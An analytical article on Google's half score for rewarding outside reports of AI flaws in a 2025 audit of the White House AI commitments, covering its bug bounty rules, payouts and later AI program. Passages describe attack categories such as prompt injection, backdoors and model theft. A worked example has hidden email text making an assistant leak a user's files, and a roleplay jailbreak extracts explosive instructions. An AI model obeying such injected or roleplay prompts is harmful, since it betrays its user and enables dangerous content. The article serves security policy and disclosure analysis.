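# Google's score on third-party vulnerability reporting in the 2025 audit of the White House AI commitments

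## What did Google promise, and how did the audit test it?

In July 2023 Google and six other companies made eight voluntary promises to the White House about the safety, security and trustworthiness of their AI systems. The fourth promise was to reward outsiders who find and report flaws in those systems. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on each promise, based on their public record. Google got one point out of two on the fourth.

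### Why pay strangers to find flaws

A bug bounty is a standing offer by a company to pay outsiders who find security flaws in its products and report them privately. The company then has a chance to repair the flaw before an attacker uses it, as ZDNET explained in *Google expands bug bounty program to include rewards for AI attack scenarios*. Security researchers call it responsible disclosure when whoever finds a flaw tells the company first and the public later, if at all. Google calls its bounty program the Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP). Google (2023) reported that it paid researchers more than $12 million in 2022 for flaws in its products.

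The case for paying outsiders to find vulnerabilities is older than generative AI. Two Google vice presidents, Richardson and Hansen (2023), wrote in *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI* that outside researchers, not the manufacturer, discover some of the biggest vulnerabilities. The case is stronger for AI because a developer tests a model before release but cannot try everything that millions of people will later type into it. SiliconANGLE (2023) explained, roughly, that the White House promise gives outsiders an incentive to look for problems the developer may miss. According to Google Cloud, the attack surface of AI (all the points where an attacker can get at a system) also shifts quickly as the technology grows.

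AI also has flaws that the older programs weren't designed to cover. Richardson and Hansen named unfair bias, manipulation of the model, and hallucinations (false output presented as fact). An engineer can usually trace an ordinary bug to some lines of code and patch them, but can't do the same for a model's readiness to give dangerous advice. It also isn't obvious that a security program should pay for reports of such behavior. Anyone who promises a bounty for AI flaws therefore has to decide what counts as one, and the White House text gives only a little guidance.

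### The 2023 commitments

The eight promises are in a three-page White House document, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In the two on safety, companies promise to have people attack their models to find weaknesses ("red-teaming") and to share information about risks. In the two on security, they promise to protect their unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and to encourage what the audit calls "third-party reporting", the fourth commitment. The other four concern public trust and range from marking AI-generated images to research on cancer and climate change.

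Google was one of the first seven companies to sign the commitments, along with Amazon, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House announced the seven on July 21, 2023, in a fact sheet that AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, lists as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen.

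Companies faced no penalty for breaking their commitments, and Wang and colleagues point out that nobody created a mechanism to monitor what the companies did or to inform the public about it. On the day of the announcement, the Associated Press reported in *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow...* (2023) that the commitments did not settle who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. In the same story, James Steyer, head of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, warned that many technology companies had a history of not living up to voluntary pledges. The White House called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The companies intended to keep them until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. Biden's executive order on AI ended with the change of administration, but nobody undid the companies'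 commitments.

### The wording of the fourth commitment

In the fourth commitment, the companies acknowledge that AI systems may still have weaknesses after thorough red-teaming. For systems within scope, they promise either to establish "bounty systems, contests, or prizes to incent the responsible disclosure of weaknesses" or "to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". The commitment gives only one example of a weakness, unsafe behaviors.

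Under this wording, a company can either set up something new or expand a program it already runs. Four days after the announcement, the law firm WilmerHale wrote in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) that existing bug bounty programs might count. The fact sheet is even looser, since it commits the companies only to "facilitating" outside discovery and reporting and doesn't mention money.

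The commitment sets no minimum payment or deadline, and it does not list the flaws that a program must cover. It also does not require the companies to publish anything about their bounties. Only the sixth commitment, on reporting what models can and cannot do, requires publication.

The phrase "systems within scope" narrows the promise further. In the July 2023 document, commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time, which included PaLM 2, then Google's leading language model. On a strict reading, Google had to offer a new bounty only for PaLM 2's successors. When the second group of companies signed in September, the White House changed the point of comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

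When Google made the promise, it presented it as already partly kept. In its statement on joining, *Our commitment to advancing bold and responsible AI, together*, Google wrote that it had already expanded its "bug hunters programs" to encourage research on AI safety and security. It did not publish the detailed reward rules for AI until October. Google's later progress report, *Fulfilling the Voluntary Industry Commitments on AI*, again listed the expansion among its security work, along with its part in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with $20 million in rewards. The contest rewards people for building AI that finds and fixes flaws in ordinary software, not for finding flaws in Google's AI, so it has little bearing on the fourth commitment.

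### Who ran the audit, and on what evidence

Jennifer Wang, the first author, was at Brown, Kayla Huang was at Harvard, and Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani were at Stanford, so "Stanford's audit" would be shorthand. They posted the paper in August 2025 and revised it in September, and an abridged version appeared in October in the proceedings of a conference on AI, ethics and society. The one earlier check that was fairly broad came in 2024, when Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories what they had done and got answers from six. Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies without asking them anything.

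The auditors used only what each company had made public, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They considered this fair because a company controls its own score by deciding what to publish. They acknowledge that the audit therefore cannot detect anything a company did without disclosing it. Except in the sixth commitment, the companies had never promised to disclose how they kept their word.

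The cut-off for evidence was December 31, 2024, about seventeen months after Google signed. Anything that a company published later does not affect its score. (A few entries in the list of references carry access dates from May 2025, among them the page behind Amazon's point for its bug bounty. The authors may simply have been checking their links.)

### From promise to score

The commitments don't specify how to decide whether a company has kept them. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote 30 indicators, yes-or-no tests worth one point each, and based each one on an excerpt from the White House document. Scoring 16 companies took 480 decisions. Each commitment has two to seven indicators. Third-party reporting has two, the fewest of any, so a company can score only 0%, 50% or 100% on it. They acknowledge that yes-or-no scoring can be reductive, but chose it because narrow questions leave the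 scorer less room for personal judgment.

The auditors first collected the main documents in which each company describes its practices: blog posts, press releases, technical reports, model cards (short fact sheets about a model), bug bounty pages, product policies and safety frameworks.

For every pair of company and indicator, the authors then used a script to ask Perplexity, an AI search service, what the company had done since the beginning of 2023 that might fit the indicator, and to request links. This wording favors the companies because it asks for anything that might earn the point. The authors checked each linked source for relevance, and they describe the tool as a supplement to their manual search. In all, they reviewed hundreds of documents. They do not call the collection exhaustive, because companies take pages down or bury them several layers deep in their websites.

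Two of the authors then scored all 480 pairs independently, giving a source and a quotation for every score. They agreed on 363 pairs, or 75.6%, and all the authors discussed the other 117 until they settled on a score for each. The paper describes the agreement as substantial, which is somewhat generous. Two people who each gave points to a random half of the pairs would agree on about half of them, so the scorers got roughly halfway from chance to full agreement. The authors attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments and the uneven detail of the companies' documents.

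They also refined the criteria for each indicator in response to these disagreements. This probably made the final scores more consistent, but the scorers had seen some of the evidence before the criteria were final.

A company scored 1 on an indicator if the search found company documents sufficient to show that it had done what the indicator describes, and 0 if the documents fell short or the search found none. A company that scored 0 may therefore still have acted without publishing enough evidence of it. This caveat matters more for some commitments than for others. A company has good reason to keep quiet about how it guards its model weights, but much less reason to hide a bug bounty, which works only if researchers know about it. Wang and colleagues found the low scores on third-party reporting "especially surprising" for this reason. Some bounties are invitation-only, though, and can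 run with little publicity.

### The two indicators for third-party reporting

The audit's two indicators follow the two branches of the White House sentence. The first bears the name "Establish bounties, contests, or prizes", and the scoring criteria in the paper's appendix set several conditions for it:

- The company establishes a bug bounty, a contest or a prize.
- The scheme gives people an incentive to disclose responsibly both vulnerabilities in the model and safety issues.
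- People outside the company can take part.
- The scheme covers the company's flagship model or AI system, which for Google the authors took to be Gemini 1.0.
- The company publishes enough for the public to judge what the scheme does and how to join it.
- "Company-wide bounty programs do not count."

The last condition is not in the White House text. It excludes a general program that pays for reports of flaws in all of a company's products, even if those products include AI.

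Other companies' results show how the auditors applied the remaining criteria. Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI models, had put up prize money for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions for AI. It got no point because the prizes did not reward people for disclosing weaknesses. Cohere, a developer of language models, had an invitation-only bounty but also got no point, because it had published too little about the bounty for the auditors to evaluate it.

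The second indicator, "Include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs", is easier to meet. The company has to explicitly expand a bounty program it already runs to cover AI systems, for example by adding components of its flagship model or new categories of vulnerability. The criteria set no level of payment and don't require the new categories to include unsafe behaviors. Salesforce, the business software company, claimed that its bug bounty fulfilled the fourth commitment, but it received no credit because it had not specified that the program covered its AI systems.

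For the first indicator, the paper's list of indicators quotes the White House sentence only up to the "or", while its table of criteria quotes the whole sentence, with both branches. Either way, each branch is worth one point, and a company needs both for full marks. Google received half because a company that only widens an existing program earns the second point but not the first, under the rule on company-wide programs.

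## What score did Google get, and on what evidence?

Google scored 50% on third-party reporting. Wang and colleagues gave it 0 for "Establish bounties, contests, or prizes" and 1 for "Include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". Their only evidence for either mark is a blog post from October 2023.

### The two marks

The audit's table for Google includes a one-line reason for each mark. The reason for the 0 is that Google "did not establish bounties" and only had an older bug bounty that covers AI. The 1 is for expanding its Vulnerability Rewards Program "to reward for attack scenarios specific to generative AI".

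The auditors gave the 0 because Google had no separate bounty for AI. Their wording is odd if read literally, since Google has run bounties for years, but company-wide programs do not count. Both marks therefore concern the same event, the expansion of the VRP.

For both marks, the auditors cited only the blog post, *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI*, by Richardson and Hansen. They did not cite the detailed reward rules that Google (2023) published as a companion to the post. Nor did they cite Google's progress report on the commitments, though they used it for other indicators, such as the one on AI research for healthcare and energy.

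### What the October 2023 post shows

Richardson and Hansen published the post on October 26, 2023, a little over three months after Google made its promise. They announced the bounty for generative AI and new work on open-source security for the AI supply chain (the outside code, data and models that go into an AI system).

This is good evidence for the point Google got. It is a dated company statement by the vice presidents in charge of trust and safety and of security engineering, published well before the audit's cut-off. In it, Google announces the kind of expansion the criterion requires.

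Google's point rests on a launch announcement, which shows that Google made an offer to outsiders but not that they found anything. On October 26, nobody had yet sent in a report under the new terms, and Google hadn't yet paid for one. The post gives only expectations, including one quoted in TechRadar's *Google adds generative AI threats to its bug bounty program*: "We expect this will spur security researchers to submit more bugs". The post also can't show that the program was still running fourteen months later, when the audit stopped collecting evidence. None of this affects the score, because neither indicator concerns results.

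The post also can't show that the bounty covered Gemini 1.0, which the auditors treated as Google's flagship model, because Google didn't release it until that December. Crouse (2023), in *Google Offers Bug Bounties for Generative AI Security Vulnerabilities*, gave Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and Agent Assist, a tool for call centers, as examples of products that Google wanted people to test. The lack of evidence about Gemini 1.0 matters only for the point that Google didn't get, because the other point doesn't depend on the flagship model.

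The post is less clear as evidence for the 0. In its subheading, Google announces "our bug bounty program specific to generative AI", which sounds like a separate program, and some of the trade press took it that way. SecurityWeek's *Google Announces Bug Bounty Program and Other Initiatives to Secure AI* gave the impression that the program was new. BetaNews' *Like Microsoft, Google wants your help to fix AI* (2023) describes it in consecutive sentences, first as Google's "own bug bounty program specific to generative AI" and then as an expansion of the existing VRP. Crouse reported only an expansion, and TechRadar referred to the "AI-focused portion" of the VRP.

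The auditors' reading is probably right. In its reward rules, Google excluded issues it already knew about "as consistent with our program", which suggests that it was adding AI to a program with settled terms. Two years later, in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced "a new AI Vulnerability Reward Program" on Google's behalf, which would be strange if Google had been running a separate AI program since 2023. Still, the reading required judgment, and Wang and colleagues did not explain how they read the subheading.

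### How the other companies scored

| Companies | Separate bounty, contest or prize | AI added to an existing bounty | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Inflection | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Apple, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The sixteen companies earned 11 of the 32 available points, an average of 34.4%. Seven companies got the point for adding AI to an existing bounty, and four got the point for a separate scheme.

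Adobe is the closest match to Google. It had extended its bug bounty to Firefly, its image generator, and to Content Credentials, a system of labels that record where an image came from. The auditors denied Adobe the other point in the same sentence they used for Google, with only the name changed. Amazon got its point because its Vulnerability Research Program accepts submissions about generative AI. The auditors found no evidence of a separate scheme there. Meta also got its point for widening an existing bounty, and the paper's references include the page for Meta's general bug bounty program.

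The auditors gave Anthropic both points based on one web page. It got the point for a separate bounty because it ran an invitation-only program for safety issues in its models, and the other because it had expanded that program with an initiative on universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its rules forbid, and a universal jailbreak works across many subjects.

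Microsoft and OpenAI also received both points. The paper's references include the page for Microsoft's Copilot Bounty Program and OpenAI's 2023 announcement of its bug bounty. BetaNews noted that Microsoft's AI Bounty Program was only a couple of weeks old when Google made its announcement.

Inflection, the startup behind the chatbot Pi, also scored 50%, but for the opposite reason. It earned the point for establishing a scheme by inviting security researchers to a small, closed pilot bounty. It got 0 for adding AI to an existing bounty because it didn't have one. Google widened a large, long-running program, so the two companies have the same score for very different programs.

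Among the companies that scored 0%, Apple's case was the closest to Google's. Apple had expanded its existing bug bounty to cover Private Cloud Compute, the servers that process requests to its AI features. The auditors gave it no credit because they judged that the bounty covered the computing system and not the AI. They found no relevant evidence on either indicator for IBM or Stability AI.

Google's 50% on this commitment is above the average for all sixteen companies but below the 71% average for the seven that signed in July 2023. None of those seven scored lower than Google. Of the nine that signed later, only Adobe scored above zero.

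Wang and colleagues were surprised by the low scores and connected them to work by Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2024), who found that companies' policies on AI bug bounties and on protecting outside researchers were unclear and uneven. Longpre and colleagues argued that researchers may hold back for fear of legal action if a company offers no safe harbor, meaning a promise not to sue or ban people who test its systems in good faith. The two papers are not fully independent, because Klyman and Bommasani worked on both. Neither of the audit's two indicators includes legal protection, so Google's 50% doesn't measure it. Heikkilä's 2024 article in *MIT Technology Review* is a more independent check. By Wang and colleagues' account, she too found less evidence of action on third-party reporting than on red-teaming or watermarking.

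A small change in scoring could also change the commitment's low rank. Its average is the second-lowest of the eight, after the 17% for protecting model weights, but the averages for red-teaming and work on society's greatest challenges are only one percentage point higher. One more point for Google would have raised the average for third-party reporting to 37.5%, above both.

### What the missing point costs Google

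Google met 23 of the audit's 30 indicators, or 76.7%. A point for a separate AI bounty would raise that to 24, or 80.0%. The other six indicators it missed fall under five commitments and include detecting insider threats to its models, sharing non-public information with government, and reporting the results of adversarial testing.

The paper has a second overall figure for Google, 72%, which comes from a different calculation. To get it, Wang and colleagues first scored each of the eight commitments as a percentage and then averaged the eight percentages:

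(66.7 + 75 + 33.3 + 50 + 100 + 85.7 + 100 + 66.7) ÷ 8 = 72.2

The fourth number is for third-party reporting. This average weights every commitment equally, however many indicators it has. This lowers Google's average because Google did well on the commitments with the most indicators. It got six of the seven points for public reporting and all eight points for watermarking and research on societal risks. Its two weakest results are on model weights, which has three indicators, and third-party reporting, which has two.

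For the same reason, the missing bounty point lowers Google's average across commitments more than its simple count. Each point is worth 3.3 percentage points in the count. In the average, a point for third-party reporting is worth 6.25 percentage points, more than a point on any other commitment, and a point for public reporting is worth 1.8.

| Measure | Google's score | With a point for a separate AI bounty |
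| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the 30 indicators | 76.7% (third) | 80.0% (joint second) |
| Average of the eight commitments | 72.2% (fourth) | 78.4% (second) |

OpenAI leads on both measures. With the extra point, Google would tie Anthropic on the count and pass both Microsoft and Anthropic on the average. So a single yes-or-no decision about a bug bounty is enough to move Google from fourth place to second.

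### The figure of 80%

One sentence in the paper's results already gives Google 80.0% without the bounty point. That was Google's total in the first version, from August 2025, and the sentence is probably a leftover. It doesn't match the auditors' own table for Google, which adds up to 23 points. The averages they give for all sixteen companies (52.3%) and for the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association (74.4%), are also correct only if Google has 23. The same sentence gives Microsoft 83.3%, although the table of individual marks puts it at 73%. The average in the abstract also differs slightly between versions, from 53% in the full paper to 54% in the version that Wang and colleagues published in the conference proceedings.

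Google probably didn't lose the point over its bounty. If Google had once had full marks on third-party reporting, the average for that commitment would have been 37.5%, but the figure in the text is 34.4%. Other passages similarly rule out five of Google's remaining six zeros as the lost point. For example, Wang and colleagues wrote that only Anthropic and OpenAI got the point for sharing information with government.

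The remaining indicator is on adversarial testing. Google described three types of external testing in its technical report on Gemini but did not report the results, and the auditors may at first have given it credit for the description. This is an inference from the surrounding text, parts of which may date from different drafts.

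## What did Google's AI bug bounty cover, and what has it become?

Google earned its one point by adding generative AI to the Abuse VRP, its bounty program for reports of ways to misuse its products. The program offered money for attacks that harm other people or Google, but not for jailbreaks. In October 2025, nine months after the audit's cut-off, Google moved AI into a separate bounty program with higher rewards, but it still doesn't pay for jailbreaks.

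### The Abuse VRP before generative AI

The Abuse VRP runs alongside Google's main VRP, which has existed since November 2010 and pays for reports of ordinary security flaws. Google intends the main program to cover practically any web service that handles reasonably sensitive user data and belongs to Google or another Alphabet company, including YouTube, DeepMind and Waymo.

The Abuse VRP covers the same services but a different kind of problem. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. For example, an app might let people import their contacts to see which friends use it. If the app doesn't limit lookups, a spammer can use the feature to build a large database of users. Adding a limit fixes the problem without removing the feature.

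Google pays for reports of abuse techniques, not single cases of abuse. For example, it may reward someone who finds a way to flood a Google Maps listing with fake reviews without setting off Google's defenses, but not someone who reports that one restaurant's ratings look fake.

The program is older than the AI rules. According to Google's *Bonus Awards Rules*, the company extended its time-limited bonuses to abuse-related reports in September 2023, a month before it published the AI rules. Two months after that publication, Crisp and Keller (2023) wrote on Google's behalf in *Establishing Reward Criteria for Reporting Bugs in AI Products* that the company had expanded its "existing Bug Hunters program", which supports the auditors' view that the bounty was not new.

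AI assistants fit the idea of an abuse risk quite well. An assistant that reads a user's email has to process any text in it, including text from an attacker. Google can't remove that ability without making the assistant useless, so it has to add protections instead.

### The rules of October 2023

Google drew on its own red team's exercises to sort attacks on AI into five categories, and marked the scenarios in each as in or out of scope.

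Prompt attacks use crafted text to make a model behave in ways the application's developers did not intend. Most of the qualifying scenarios were prompt injections, in which hidden or hostile text makes an AI system act against its user's interests. An injection qualified if the victim couldn't see it and it changed the victim's account or assets, or if it affected a tool whose answers determine what happens to other people, such as a filter that suspends accounts. Google would also pay researchers for extracting a preamble, the instructions a developer gives a model before the conversation starts, but only if it contained sensitive information.

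In training data extraction, an attacker gets a model to reproduce text from its training data word for word. A private person's medical details would qualify, but a paragraph from a public website would not. (Google gives "membership inference" as another name for this, though researchers usually use that term for working out whether a particular record was in the training data.)

The category for manipulating models covers attackers who secretly change how a model behaves, for example by tampering with its training data or exploiting a backdoor, a specific input that reliably triggers behavior the attacker has chosen. Google would pay for either only if the model's output then changed a victim's account or data. A backdoor phrase that made an assistant delete a victim's files would qualify, but one that only made a chatbot recommend a certain brand of shoes would not.

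An adversarial perturbation is an input that reliably produces a very unexpected output. For example, an attacker might alter a malicious file so that an AI scanner always classifies it as safe, which would qualify for the bounty because the scanner is a security control. An altered photo of a cat that a model always labels as a toaster would not qualify unless someone could use the mistake to cause harm.

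For model theft, a researcher had to extract the exact architecture or weights of a confidential model. Requiring an exact copy is strict, because a competitor could still learn a lot from a good approximation.

Researchers could also report unlisted flaws in AI tools if they clearly met the program's general standard for a security or abuse issue. Google excluded possible copyright violations and harmful uses of AI that other tools already make possible, such as finding a vulnerability in open-source code that a public scanner would also find.

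Google didn't state a single principle behind these distinctions, but they are fairly consistent. Qualifying scenarios involved harm to another user, exposure of sensitive data, or damage to Google's own assets and defenses. Strange or offensive output was not enough to qualify. Google came close to stating the principle in the category for perturbations, where it excluded errors with no "feasible path to Google or user harm".

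The main exclusion was for content that people generate in their own sessions. It covered jailbreaks, hallucinations and other factually wrong answers, which users of Google's AI products could already report through a separate channel. Richardson and Hansen warned about hallucinations in their announcement the same day, yet nobody could earn a reward for reporting them.

### A prompt injection beside a jailbreak

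Suppose Ana asks Google's assistant to summarize her unread email. One message, sent by an attacker, contains an instruction in white text on a white background to share her folder of tax documents with an outside address. Ana can't see the instruction, but the assistant follows it and still gives her an ordinary summary. A researcher who demonstrated this attack would have qualified for a reward, because the injected instruction was invisible to the victim and changed her account.

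Ben asks the same assistant how to make an explosive, and it refuses. He then jailbreaks it by asking it to play a retired chemist telling his grandson about his old job, and it gives him the instructions. The text appears only in Ben's own session, and he asked for it. Google would have paid him nothing and directed him to the other reporting channel.

If Ben's trick works for everyone, it could do far more harm than the attack on Ana, which leaked one folder. The two techniques are closely related, since both use crafted text to get a model to do something it shouldn't. Google distinguishes them by whether the attack has a direct victim. That makes reports easier to judge, because a reviewer can check whether a stranger could open Ana's folder, but it excludes harm to people who never used the product.

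### Rewards and results by the end of 2024

With AI in its scope, the Abuse VRP offered Google's usual rewards for abuse reports, from $100 to $13,337. The amount depended on how much harm an attack could do and how likely it was to succeed:

| | High impact | Medium impact | Low impact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High probability | up to $13,337 | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 |
| Medium probability | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 | $100 to $500 |
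| Low probability | $1,337 | $100 to $500 | public credit only |

The odd amounts are a joke, because "1337" is hacker spelling for "leet", or elite. Impact includes the number of users at risk. Probability depends partly on what the attacker needs beforehand and whether the victim would notice. An attack like the one on Ana could affect many people, but it works only if they ask the assistant about the attacker's email. A panel might therefore rate it high impact and medium probability, worth $3,133.70 to $5,000. Google left the final amount to the panel's discretion and could cancel the program at any time.

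Google also pays for flaws found at bugSWAT, its invitation-only live hacking event. In 2023 it ran one that targeted products built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Google's *Vulnerability Reward Program* (2024), a review of the previous year, lists 35 reports from the event and more than $87,000 in rewards. It highlights two findings. One was an attack on Bard that, much like the one on Ana, used a prompt injection to steal data. The three researchers behind the other said in the title of their own account that they had earned $50,000 from hacking Google's AI. If all of that money came from the event, they earned more than half of the total.

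These results are good evidence that outsiders found real flaws in Google's AI, but weaker evidence about the October 2023 rules, because Google didn't give the month of the event and it may have taken place before the company published the rules. However, in the same review, Google described the rules as one way it was carrying out its White House commitments.

The standing offer brought in more reports but less money. A year later, Google (2025) reported that the first year of AI bounties had produced more than 150 bug reports and over $55,000 in rewards. One report in six had led to "key improvements", which makes about 25. This is the closest Google came to a count of flaws fixed, and it didn't describe the improvements. (The review also repeats the figures for the 2023 event, so it would be easy to count them twice.)

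The $55,000 averages about $370 per report, against roughly $2,500 at the live event. Part of the gap probably comes from reports that earned nothing, since anyone could send one in. Google didn't publish how many it rejected, or how many of those were jailbreaks. The Abuse VRP as a whole paid over $290,000 in 2024 for more than 250 valid bugs. All of Google's bounties together paid almost $12 million, of which AI made up around half a percent.

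Google held two more bugSWAT events before the cut-off, in Las Vegas in August 2024 and in Málaga that October. Researchers earned $370,000 across both events, but Google didn't say how much was for flaws in AI.

### A separate program for AI

On October 6, 2025, Google launched the AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP) and moved the AI issues out of the Abuse VRP. Two Google employees, Parsons and Bennett, explained the change by saying that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear" (TechRadar, *Google launches AI bug bounties*). They also acknowledged confusion about how Google handled reports of AI abuse. Google had been using different reward tables for abuse and for security flaws, and an attack like the one on Ana could plausibly belong in either. One panel now reviews every report and pays the highest amount that either type of reward allows.

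The new program counts a flaw as an AI issue only if interaction with a language model or other generative AI is an integral part of it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. By that test, an ordinary login bug on the Gemini website would not be an AI issue.

Google also changed how it sorts the flaws. The 2023 categories were mostly types of attack, with conditions about the harm attached. The eight categories of the AI VRP are mostly types of harm. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists the main ones:

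- changing a victim's account or data
- leaking sensitive information without the user's approval
- extracting a model's parameters
- persistently manipulating a victim's AI environment
- using server-side features without authorization
- making a service persistently unavailable
- planting convincing phishing content on Google-branded sites, where other users will see it without a warning

The reward depends on both the product and the harm. Google's flagship tier includes the AI features in Search, the Gemini apps, and core Workspace applications such as Gmail and Drive. The standard tier includes AI Studio, Jules and the less central Workspace applications, and a third tier covers most other products that use AI. Google pays up to $20,000 for reports of an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and up to $15,000 in a standard one. For the theft of sensitive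 data, the maximum is $15,000 in the flagship and standard tiers and $10,000 in the third.

The maximum reward is $20,000, about 50% more than the $13,337 that the Abuse VRP offered. Bonuses for novel flaws and well-written reports can raise it to $30,000.

### Why jailbreaks stayed out

Google again excluded jailbreaks, along with what it calls alignment issues. It told researchers that a reward program was not "the right format for addressing content-related issues", because its bounties are meant to bring in reports of security flaws and abuse. It still wants reports of jailbreaks, but through each product's feedback function.

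Kotsovinos and Flynn gave a more practical reason. The feedback function automatically records details such as the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behavior. The fix is also different, since the teams have to retrain the model and can't just patch one product. These are sensible reasons for collecting the reports elsewhere, but they don't explain why Google couldn't pay for the best of them. Anthropic's bounty for universal jailbreaks, which the auditors credited, suggests that a company can pay for such reports if it limits the offer to the most serious cases.

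Press reports on the new program disagree about prompt injections. SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine listed them as out of scope, while TechRadar included them among the flaws that Google would pay for. Google's own examples mostly resolve the disagreement. According to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, they include an injected prompt that makes Google Home unlock a door and another that summarizes someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker. So an injection can earn a reward if it causes one of the harms on Google's list, but not just for changing what a model writes. Google made nearly the same distinction in 2023.

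### Much larger payouts in 2025

Google paid far more for AI flaws in 2025 than in the first year of the bounty, and much of the increase came before the AI VRP existed. In April 2025 it held a bugSWAT in Tokyo devoted to AI, where researchers filed more than 70 reports and earned over $400,000, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. Google calls this its first dedicated AI bugSWAT, although the 2023 event also targeted language models.

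AI was also one of several targets at bugSWAT, a live hacking event in Mexico City that October, around the launch of the AI VRP. SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $458,000 at Live Hacking Event* reported 38 participants and 107 reports. Google later put the rewards at $566,000, but that total includes rewards for flaws in Android and Google Cloud.

In 2025, Google paid about $890,000 for AI flaws, roughly sixteen times what it paid in the first year of AI bounties and about 5% of the $17.1 million it paid across all its programs. SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* attributes the entire $890,000 to the AI VRP, but that can't be right, because the program began only in October. heise online's *Google* gives $390,000 for the new program and $890,000 for AI as a whole. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* has the same total but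 only $350,000 for the new program. By either figure, the new program paid several times as much in under three months as the standing offer did in its first year.

When Kotsovinos and Flynn announced the AI VRP, they wrote that Google had already paid over $430,000 for AI-related issues. But Google's figures for the 2023 event, the first year of the standing offer and the Tokyo event add up to more than $540,000. Kotsovinos and Flynn may have left out rewards that Google paid through other programs.

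Google's other bounty programs cover some flaws in AI features. In 2025 Google added reward categories for AI features to its Chrome bounty. Researchers also earned rewards in the Android program for flaws in how Gemini runs on phones, including one that let them get past the lock screen. It isn't clear whether the $890,000 includes any of these rewards.

### Other bounties changed in 2026

In 2026 Google revised several of its other bounties as AI tools made it much easier to find bugs, or to produce reports that only seem to describe bugs. *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (Paganini, May 2026) reported that the top Android reward had risen to $1.5 million while Chrome payouts had fallen. Researchers cited by SecurityWeek said some Chrome rewards had dropped to a tenth of their previous size, though Google expected its total spending on rewards to rise.

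The bounty for Google's open-source software changed the most. In March, Google described a "massive surge in AI-generated reports", some with invented explanations of how an attacker could trigger a flaw. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, wrote that Google responded by demanding stronger proof for some reports and ending rewards for certain minor flaws. These changes weren't enough, and on October 1 Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities under that program because the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid. It plans to give an update in early 2027.

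The pause did not extend to the AI VRP. Poireault (2026) explained in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* that flaws in open-source projects closely linked to Google's AI products go to the AI VRP instead, and Google encouraged researchers to try its other bounties during the pause. This could send more automated reports to the AI VRP. Google already requires researchers who report to the AI VRP to verify a flaw themselves and explain the threat in plain language, which should discourage some reports of invented flaws.

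## Is the half mark a fair measure of what Google did?

If the score measures whether Google kept its promise, half marks are too low, because the White House let companies choose between two ways of keeping it and Google took one. Half is about right as a measure of how well Google rewarded outsiders for finding flaws in its AI, since its bounty paid for security flaws and abuse but not for most unsafe behavior. However, that gap isn't why Google lost the point, and the auditors gave full marks to OpenAI, whose bounty had much the same gap.

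### How a choice became two tests

The fourth commitment offers two routes joined by "or", so on an ordinary reading Google did what it promised by widening its existing bounty. Wang and colleagues required both routes for full marks.

The audit describes every indicator as a verbatim excerpt from the commitments, but its excerpt about existing bounties omits the "or" that made adding AI to an existing bounty one of two options. The list of indicators replaces the other option and the "or" with an ellipsis. The table of criteria drops even the ellipsis, so the text reads as if every company had promised to add AI to an existing bounty.

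The auditors treated similar wording differently elsewhere. In the second commitment, companies promise to "establish or join" a forum on AI safety practices. The auditors wrote one indicator that a company could meet either way, and all sixteen got the point for joining a consortium that a US government body had set up. If the auditors had split that sentence as they split the one on bounties, many companies would have lost a point for not founding a forum. They also accepted either half of "provenance and/or watermarking". They made separate indicators for "audio or visual content", but that phrase describes what the promise covers and doesn't offer a choice.

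The problem also affects Inflection, a startup with no older bounty, which can't get full marks until it expands the program it has just created. When other indicators didn't apply to a company, the auditors gave it the point by default. Nvidia, for example, got its points for watermarking because its flagship models don't generate audio or images.

Suppose the auditors had used a single test that a company passes by taking either route. Eight of the sixteen companies would pass, and the average for the commitment would rise from 34% to 50%, which would make it the fourth-lowest of the eight instead of the second-lowest. The overall results would change as follows:

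| Company | Points out of 30, as scored | Points out of 29, with one either-or test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 25 (83.3%) | 24 (82.8%) |
| Anthropic | 24 (80.0%) | 23 (79.3%) |
| Google | 23 (76.7%) | 23 (79.3%) |
| Microsoft | 22 (73.3%) | 21 (72.4%) |

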